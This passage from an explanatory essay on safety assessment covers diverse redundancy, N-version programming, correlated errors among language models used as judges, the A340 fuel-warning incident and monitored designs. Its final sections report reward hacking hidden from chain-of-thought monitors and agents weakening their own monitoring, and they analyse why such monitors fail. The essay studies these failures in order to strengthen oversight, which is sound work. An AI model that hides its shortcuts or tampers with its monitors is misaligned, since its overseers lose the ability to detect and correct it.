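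Some safety claims exceed this limit. EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* describes the British version of the EPR, a later reactor design, which has a non-computerised safety system beside two computerised platforms. Zhao and colleagues report that the claimed probability of failure on demand for its combined safety systems is 10⁻⁹. No set of channels could justify that figure if C were 10⁻⁵. Accepting it means believing that a single cause has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of defeating all the systems, which no test could confirm.

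Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to allow for linked doubts without using C. An assessor states a confidence level for each claim, then multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. The total doubt is at most 15% because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the doubts are linked.

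The assessor still has up to 15% doubt about the 10⁻⁸ in this result, and the method does not estimate how unreliable the system would be if that doubt were justified. If both doubts have the same source, there could be a 5% chance that both claims are wrong, and the system could then be very unreliable. A regulator who wants a single probability of failure still has to judge how likely it is that both claims are wrong.

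### What a clean test record adds

If a simulator keeps producing similar demands, a system that passes the first test will probably pass the rest, so assessors learn little from the later tests. Subsequent work on conservative Bayesian inference showed that when assessors cannot rule out such correlation between test results, a long run without failures can lower their confidence in an ordinary system.

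Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is good, failing on one demand in 10,000, and 10% confident that it is bad, failing on one in 100. Suppose also that the bad system's test demands are so alike that if it passes the first, it passes them all. The bad system then has a 99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. If tests of the good system are independent, it has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, a 37% chance of passing 10,000, and less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000.

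A longer clean record is stronger evidence that the system is bad. The assessor's confidence falls from 90% to 89% after 1,000 successes, 77% after 10,000, and 6% after 50,000. Even a good system should have failed a few times in 50,000 independent tests, so a clean record suggests that something is wrong with the testing. The combination of assumptions is deliberately unfavourable, but an assessor who has no grounds to exclude it has to allow for it. The remedy is to check that the test demands vary.

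A perfect system passes every test, so a clean record of any length is plausible if the system may be perfect. If the assessor had been 90% confident that the system was perfect, that confidence would have stayed just above 90% after any number of successful tests. The possibility of perfection therefore has a limited advantage, because successful tests would not lower the assessor's confidence but would barely raise it.

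Even with independent tests, the least favourable prior can keep confidence in perfection from rising, because an imperfect program might fail so rarely that it would pass any practical test. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection". A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below a very small number, q, chosen so that the channel will probably never fail in its working life. Their example is a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years. If q is 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect channel has at least a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands.

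If pB now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

P(system fails) ≤ q × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect channel. It does not include pA, because those failures might all happen on demands on which A also fails. Zhao and colleagues found that, for some combinations of values, test results change this bound more than they change a bound based on strict perfection, and the result is less pessimistic.

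But the bound stays low only if q is very small. With q at 10⁻⁴ and the earlier values of pA and pB, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ before adding C, eleven times the result for strict perfection. With q at 10⁻⁶, it falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. By the 3/p rule, however, showing by testing alone that B fails on no more than one demand in a million would take three million tests, or 28 years at five minutes each. Quasi-perfection therefore helps an assessor with a modest target, but for a strict target, most of the confidence must still come from analysing the design.

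### Where pB comes from

Nobody has measured pB for a real shutdown system. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing it, and they use a cautious value of 10⁻². They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software.

In principle, an assessor could estimate pB from the history of similar channels. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence that pB is no more than 10⁻² would require 300 comparable channels, none of which had a critical fault, and 10⁻⁴ would require 30,000. A fault may exist for decades without causing a failure, so the assessor would have to know that the channels were free of faults, not just that they had worked. Littlewood and Rushby point to the good record of the most carefully checked aircraft software, but Littlewood and colleagues call the success of earlier systems relatively weak evidence for a new one, because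 the new system has unique features and the development methods have usually changed.

The 10⁻² figure is a judgement, but the conclusion holds even if that figure is somewhat optimistic. If the true figure were 10⁻¹, the bound would rise to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, still nine times better than the complex channel alone.

A wrong specification is a more serious problem, because a flawless proof can start from one. Littlewood and colleagues report that a high proportion of serious design faults come from misunderstanding what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore speak of perfection instead of correctness. A channel that follows a mistaken specification may be correct, but it is not perfect if it fails to shut down the reactor when it should. If the same mistake affects both channels, it belongs in C.

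The bound also applies only to emergencies that both channels can handle. At Sizewell, the hard-wired system was not meant to cover the least likely faults. For those, the assessor has to set pB at 1 and rely on the primary system's 10⁻³. That can be reasonable, because the risk also depends on how often the fault occurs. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, protection with a 10⁻³ chance of failing allows an accident once in ten million years. The second system matters more for frequent faults. If a fault occurs every year, even protection with the combined failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ allows an accident once in 50,000 years.

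### What counts as simple

An assessor cannot set pB at 10⁻² just because the designer calls the channel simple. Littlewood and colleagues argue that even surprisingly small programs must be assumed to contain design faults, and that nobody can justify claiming that a program of even relatively modest complexity is perfect.

Size alone is a poor test of a program's simplicity, since a short program can have an enormous range of possible inputs. A system that reads 50 sensors, each on a scale of 100 points, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of readings, and checking one a second would take about 10⁹² years. A circuit that only registers whether each of ten readings is above its limit has 1,024 combinations. If timing does not matter, an engineer could check them all at the same rate in 17 minutes.

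Hard-wiring a channel is not enough either. Hardware designers have usually kept circuits simple because extra parts make breakdowns more likely, and simplicity also leaves less room for design faults. But modern chips can be as complex as software and contain the same kinds of mistakes. Even simple circuits can break down, and possible perfection concerns only design faults, so the assessor has to add the chance of a breakdown separately.

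A better criterion is whether an assessor can examine everything the channel might do that affects safety. This usually means the channel does only the safety job and other functions cannot interfere with it. Littlewood and colleagues consider such isolation essentially the only practical way to support a claim that a system has no safety-critical faults. An assessor can check for it in the design documents before anyone switches the channel on.

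If the backup fails this test, the assessor has two complex channels and can no longer use the product bound. Littlewood and colleagues suggest, based on some experimental evidence, that adding a second, different program makes a system little more than ten times as reliable. At Sizewell, that would have reduced the probability of failure on demand from 10⁻³ for the primary system alone to about 10⁻⁴ for the two systems together. A backup simple enough to justify 99% confidence in its perfection reduces it to 2 × 10⁻⁵, including the allowance for common causes.

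## The Knight and Leveson experiment: do separately written programs fail independently?

A complex channel can have a very simple backup only if there is a simple safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. An aircraft has to keep flying, so a backup for its flight controls has to do much of the same complex job. A second copy of the same program does not protect against design faults. On the Ariane 5 rocket, the identical backup computer failed along with the main one. N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system follows the majority.

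Early estimates of the benefit of multi-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson published results from the first experiment designed to test this assumption in 1985, and a fuller account in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports how often 27 programs written for the same task failed together.

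### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other 18. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The task came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson corrected. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other.

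The students debugged their programs with 15 sample inputs and any tests they wrote themselves. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because using the same set for every program might have removed the same faults from all of them.

They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had itself undergone several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so if such events occur every ten minutes, the test covered about 20 years of use.

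Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average was about 700 failures per million inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, although their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened less than once if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

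Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One California program failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia program failed. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would most likely have had no failures in common.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from the specification.

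### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Nearly five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers for the result. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27%. They conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Those tests only decided whether a program could enter the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely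 to catch the faults that made programs fail together.

Avizienis and his colleagues developed six programs under stricter rules and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that this was weak evidence about joint failures, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification for the six programs also ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment.

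The most convincing answer to the critics was a NASA-led replication with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Like Knight and Leveson, the team rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

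The objection to student programmers still has some force, because nobody knows whether professional teams would share as many failures. But a program by an Irvine programmer with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with one by a Virginia student who had none. Anyone who multiplies failure rates needs evidence that the failures are independent, and the critics had not tested for independence.

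### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

As in the analysis of Sizewell B, failures coincide because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already modelled this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They consider all the programs that teams might write for a job. The difficulty of an input x, written here as d(x), is the proportion of those programs that would fail on it.

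If two teams work separately, each program fails on x with probability d(x), and both fail with probability d(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of d(x)² over all inputs, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (average of d)² + variance of d.

Multiplying the two failure rates would give the squared average. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real task. So we can expect the programs to fail together at a higher rate than this product, even if the teams never had any contact.

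Knight and Leveson's failure counts show how large the variance can be. If the programs failed independently, squaring their average failure rate would give one joint failure in about two million inputs. The average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs in a million, which is 26 times as often.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages. What is hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

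P(both fail) = pA × pB + covariance of dA and dB.

Here pA and pB are the average failure rates under the two methods. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that, for each method, one input in 100 is hard. A tenth of the programs written by that method fail on any given hard input, and none fail on the other inputs. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average, and if two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million.

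| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Covariance | Both programs fail on |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 input in 10,000 |
| Half | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 input in 20,000 |
| One in 100 | 0 | 1 input in a million |
| None | −10⁻⁶ | no inputs |

If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the programs fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Halving the overlap only halves the joint failure rate. It therefore makes sense to require teams to use different methods, but a joint failure rate of one in a million is possible only if almost none of the hard inputs are hard for both.

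An assessor cannot measure the covariance for a new system, because measuring the difficulty of even one input would require many separately written programs, and a real project usually has two or three. Eckhardt and Lee instead tried hypothetical but plausible distributions of difficulty. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and the target was one failure in a billion. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would meet the target, but with varying difficulty it took 17. And if most programmers would get certain inputs wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

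### How much redundancy gains

Redundancy can still help when programs do not fail independently. When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority result, the average failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that every controlled experiment they knew of found some benefit on average.

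They also warn that reliability varies widely around the average. Some groups of three programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. An airline buys one system, and an assessor who knows only the average cannot tell whether it is one of the more reliable ones.

Service records also don't show whether using different programs made systems more reliable. The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 use differently written programs in their flight controls, and in 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no report of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in any system built this way. That is encouraging, but the individual programs may have been reliable enough to achieve this record alone. The programs had sometimes disagreed in service, but a disagreement can come from a temporary hardware fault as well as from a design fault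 that the other programs corrected. Regulators treated the diversity as an additional reason for confidence, and Airbus's certification did not rely on it.

Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777. Keeping programming teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, which helps to catch mistaken requirements. This is a serious drawback, because a mistaken requirement can end up in every version.

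### How redundancy can add risk

Extra channels need equipment to detect a failure and switch over, and that equipment can fail too. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that a backup for the switching equipment does not solve this, because the backup would need switching equipment as well. At some point the system depends on a single part that has to work.

A failure can also damage other parts. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of a catastrophe is 2.8%. With four, it rises to 3.9%, because the extra engines almost eliminate the risk of losing all power but double the risk of an explosion. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that the 777 is safer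 with two engines.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work Downer draws on, adds two problems caused by human behavior. If several people are responsible for the same check, each may rely on the others to do it properly. Sagan calls this social shirking. He also describes overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup.

Downer's account of a British Airways flight in June 1982 shows both a shared weakness and misplaced trust. Volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, and they restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. The engines all took in the same air, though they had no common part that an inspector could have pointed to. The industry had considered the loss of four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

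### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made it easy to write many versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. Developers also use one model to check another's answers. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

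*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

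Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models also agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This suggests that better models may not be better checks on each other.

Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. When every model gives the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the key may be mistaken. Better models would agree more often on questions with a faulty key, so these errors could account for part of the trend.

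Another difficulty is that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity score:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is about 81%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

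Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because hard questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes than easy ones. The researchers have not established the cause.

The models in these measurements are now old, but newer models show the same problem. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

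The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since the weaker models' votes counted equally. Still, if 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority would be right on 95% of questions.

### Using one model to check another

A model that marks answers from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge cannot recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

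Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not be enough to avoid this bias, because models from different companies can also make similar mistakes.

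A checker with high overall accuracy can still miss many of another model's mistakes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a checker answers 90% of four-option questions correctly and passes the other model's wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If their errors were independent, the checker would be wrong on 10% of the questions the other model got wrong, and would give the same wrong answer on a third of those. It would pass about 3% of the mistakes. Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the other model got wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data. The checker then passes 30% of the mistakes, although its overall accuracy is still 90%.

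Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem for some kinds of work. Goel and colleagues note that checking a solution can be easier than producing one. For instance, a checker that runs a program on test cases gets evidence that does not depend on its training. But a checker that only reads the program may miss the same fault the program's author missed.

Before relying on a checker, an assessor should therefore give it a large sample of the other model's known mistakes and count how many it wrongly accepts. This is much quicker than waiting for joint failures in use. The result applies only to that pair of models and that kind of task, and the sample can include only mistakes that somebody has already found by other means.

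## The Airbus A340 fuel warning: when a monitor can be relied on

A checker that has to answer the same questions as the model it checks can easily make the same mistakes. A monitor usually has a simpler task than the component it monitors, because it only has to detect when something dangerous is happening. The Airbus A340 had a separate low-fuel alarm of this kind, but when two engines on one of these aircraft ran short of fuel on 8 February 2005, the alarm never reached the pilots.

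### Two engines without fuel

The aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board. About 11 hours after takeoff, one of its four engines lost power, and the pilots suspected a fuel leak. A few minutes later a second engine began to fail, but it recovered when the captain opened the valves connecting the engines' fuel supplies. There was no leak. According to *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), the aircraft still had more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but the tanks feeding those two engines were empty. The plane landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

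Each engine drew fuel from its own tank, and a computer was supposed to refill these tanks from the aircraft's other tanks during the flight. The aircraft had two such computers. Each calculated a score for its own health, and the one with the higher score controlled the system. Almost eight hours before the first engine stopped, the controlling computer lost the outputs that operated the pumps and valves, along with the data links that carried its warnings. Control should then have passed to the other computer. It didn't, probably because earlier faults had left that computer with an even lower score.

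The pilots should have had a warning within minutes, and several more as the tanks emptied, but all of these warnings depended on the failed links. A separate device would have sent its own signal once a tank fell to roughly 700 to 840 kg, but the designers had programmed the flight warning computer to ignore this signal unless both fuel computers had failed. One fuel computer was still sending fuel quantities, so the warning computer treated it as working.

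A fuel computer could stay in charge when its commands no longer reached the pumps, and any working computer could silence the backup alarm, even one that was not in charge. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer is healthy. This was a common-cause failure in the requirements. They suggest that the designers silenced the backup to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more accurately.

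There was also an ordinary software fault. A checking processor inside the computer in charge should have shut that computer down when the low-fuel warning was not sent, but programming errors prevented this.

Part of Barnett's reconstruction is inference. Both fuel computers passed their tests after the flight, and their memories kept only the last eight faults, so later faults had overwritten some of the earliest. The explanation for the missing backup alarm is more certain, because it follows from how the warning computer was programmed.

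### Why the pilots were not worried

Each fuel computer contained another monitor. One processor commanded the pumps and valves, while a second calculated the commands independently and shut the computer down if the two sets differed. The processors' clocks tended to drift apart, which made the commands differ when nothing was wrong. In the three months before the incident, 39% of flights by the airline's A340-600s recorded a fuel computer fault. The airline told its crews that they did not have to log a single fault if one reset cleared it.

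On this flight, one computer showed a fault soon after takeoff and the pilots could not reset it. According to Barnett, this did not worry them any further, because such faults had become routine. They looked at the fuel display six times after the refilling stopped, never for longer than about 12 seconds. Nobody required them to check how the fuel was distributed, and the total was correct.

European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on helicopters but not on large airliners. The American regulator proposed a low-fuel warning for airliners in 1987 but withdrew the proposal in 2002. After the incident, Airbus wired the backup signal directly to the warning computers and changed the computers' software so that either source could trigger the alarm. Italian and Irish investigators of other incidents also called for independent low-fuel warnings.

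### How monitored designs work

In a monitored design, a complex component performs the system's function and a simple one, the monitor, checks a safety property. When the monitor raises an alarm, other systems ignore the complex component's output. This turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function, so something else has to take over or make the loss harmless.

Aviation guidelines suggest that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest level, can consist of a Level C working component and a Level A monitor. Most of the rigorous checking then goes into the monitor, which is the smaller part.

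Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the property a monitor checks from the safety case. They advise against using the complex component's own software requirements, because critical software usually meets these and the mistake is often in the requirements themselves. For the A340, they suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have been wrong hours before any tank ran low. The aircraft had a warning for failed transfers, but that warning relied on the computer that had failed. The backup alarm had a separate route to the warning computer, but it checked a property that changed only late in the incident.

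In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of monitored design called Simplex. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that Simplex runs two controllers side by side. One is built for performance and may use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. The other uses conservative methods and is easier to trust. The designer defines a safe region, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and a smaller recovery region, from which the conservative controller can always keep the system safe. At the edge of the recovery region, control switches to the conservative controller.

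The switch has to happen this early because a failure can become unavoidable before it occurs. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a stationary lorry, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The trusted controller has to take over when the car is at least 40 metres from the lorry, while the car is still behaving normally.

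The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex, and a second controller, based on the older 747's, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

If the monitor is small, engineers can prove that its program meets its specification. They can also generate the program automatically with "runtime verification" tools, which turn a requirement written in a formal language into a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the requirement is violated. This removes the risk of a programmer miscoding the check, but any mistake in the requirement carries over to the monitor.

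### When the monitor has to see

Simplex works well if the controller is the hardest part of the system to trust. In a self-driving car, the software that interprets the sensor data is even harder to trust. If the trusted controller relies on the main system's interpretation of that data, it can hit any obstacle the main system fails to detect.

Giving the monitor its own vision does not easily solve this. Jackson and colleagues argue that a car's monitor should be verifiable, intervene only when needed, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, but they doubt that a conventional monitor can do all three. Snowflakes, for example, reflect the laser pulses that many self-driving cars use to measure distance. A simple monitor that reacts to every nearby reflection will brake for snow. If it reacts only when at least a tenth of the pulses come back from nearby, it can miss a motorcycle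 that reflects fewer. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes a more complex program, which may be too hard to verify.

An alternative, Certified Control, requires the complex controller to support each proposed action with evidence. The controller sends the monitor a certificate containing the action and sensor readings that support it. Suppose the action is to continue at the present speed. A laser reflection from a distant point is direct evidence that nothing blocks the line to that point, so the controller selects enough reflections to cover the path ahead. It can use any method to find them, including a neural network. The monitor only has to check that the readings are genuine and leave no gap large enough to hide an obstacle of a given size. If the certificate fails either check, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

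The monitor can use readings supplied by an untrusted controller because the sensors sign them cryptographically. The controller can choose which readings to pass on but cannot invent or alter them.

Jackson and colleagues formally verified a checker for certificates based on laser data and tried the design on a race car. They had not formally verified the certificates for staying in a lane, which rely on camera images. The design still depends on working sensors, brakes and steering. A child could also run into a clear path a second later, so the safety argument has to cover movement.

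### Missed alarms and false alarms

A monitor can miss a dangerous failure or raise an alarm when there isn't one. Littlewood and Rushby give a bound on the risk from both, which in slightly simpler notation is

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × P1) + c2 × (M2 + FB × P2).

The first half covers missed alarms. c1 is the harm from one missed alarm, FA is how often the complex component fails dangerously, and P1 is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a failure. Multiplying FA by P1 is valid for the same reason as at Sizewell B, where the backup was possibly perfect. M1 is the rate of missed failures caused by anything the monitor and the complex component share, such as a sensor.

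The second half covers false alarms. Here c2 is the harm a false alarm causes, P2 is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could produce false alarms, and FB is how often the monitor would produce them if it had such a fault. M2 is the rate of false alarms from shared parts.

Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻³ a plausible value for P1. They also think testing the monitor could support an FB of about 10⁻³ per hour, in which case a P2 of about 10⁻³ might be enough. The table uses these values, sets M1 at 1% of FA, ignores M2, and counts the harm from one missed alarm as 1.

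| Dangerous failures per hour (FA) | Harm from a false alarm (c2) | Risk without a monitor | Risk with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the monitor makes the system ten times as dangerous. The component is already so reliable that the monitor can prevent few failures, and each false alarm does as much harm as a real failure. In the first row, where a false alarm does little harm, the same monitor reduces the risk by a factor of more than 80. A false low-fuel warning would be closer to the first row, since the pilots would only have to work through a checklist.

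False alarms can be much more harmful than that. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went through a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

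That monitor met its requirements, so even a perfect score on P2 would not have prevented the false alarm. The formula assumes that the monitored property matches the danger, and an assessor has to judge separately how often it doesn't. If the property in the table's first row missed 5% of dangerous failures, it would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the risk, about four times the total from everything else. Further work to prove the monitor's program correct would then reduce the risk very little.

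### Conditions for trusting a monitor

These cases suggest four conditions that a monitor should meet before an assessor relies on it.

1. It checks a definite property that is closely tied to the harm. The roll-rate limit on Flight 903 was definite but a poor sign of faulty data.

2. There is a safe state to fall back on, and the alarm comes early enough to reach it. If stopping is itself dangerous, as it often is in the air, false alarms become much more costly.

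3. Its inputs are independent of the component it watches, or the component cannot alter them. The A340's backup signal only partly met this condition, because it came from the same units that supplied measurements to the fuel computers. A fault in those units could have defeated both.

4. The component cannot silence the monitor or affect how others treat its alarms. The A340 failed this condition outright, since a fuel computer that appeared to be working was enough to suppress the backup.

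An assessor can check most of this from the design documents. The rule that silenced the A340's alarm was in the warning computer's logic before takeoff, and anyone who asked what could suppress the alarm would have found it. How well the property matches the danger is harder to judge in advance, because that depends on situations the designers may not have imagined.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

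Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers can monitor this text, often with another model, for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, according to a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions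 of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

If the 26% reflects a rise in the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Even a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would miss the silent ones. By these figures, it could reduce undetected hacks by a factor of at most about nine at the start of training and less than three at the end. The monitors in the table reduce missed failures by a factor of about 90. The run was small, and hacks in training differ from dangerous acts in use, so the exact factors may not carry over to other models. But they are far smaller than the reduction a P1 of 10⁻³ would give.

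Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This policy is sensible because it removes one way for training to corrupt the monitor's input, but the input still isn't independent, since the model writes it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. Some reasoning may also never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

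The other conditions are difficult to meet too. A simple program can easily check that an agent has not changed any file outside a given folder, but this covers only some of the harm. Whether a model is deceiving anyone is closely tied to harm, but no simple program can check it. Stopping an agent is usually safe while it is drafting code, but may not be when it is halfway through moving a company's database. The agent must also have no influence over the monitor, yet OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

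False alarms are likely to be a practical problem as well. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 alarms a day, and only about one in a thousand would be real. They might soon treat the alarms as the A340 crews treated fuel computer faults.

A monitor that checks an agent's actions can meet more of the conditions than one that reads its reasoning, which fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to guard AI with simpler systems. The monitor could run on a separate machine that the agent has no permission to change, use records made by the operating system, and block a forbidden action before it happens. Certified Control suggests a way to extend this to more complicated tasks by requiring the agent to supply evidence that a small program can check and the agent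 cannot forge. For a change to a program, the evidence might be a proof that the new version still meets a fixed specification.

Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile because it can reveal plans that fixed rules don't cover. But before giving it any weight, an assessor should ask for the training records and check whether any penalty or reward could have affected it. A developer's statement that it does not train on reasoning is not enough, because Google's penalty affected the reasoning by accident.

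## Airliners, Concorde and the 737 MAX: confidence from earlier designs

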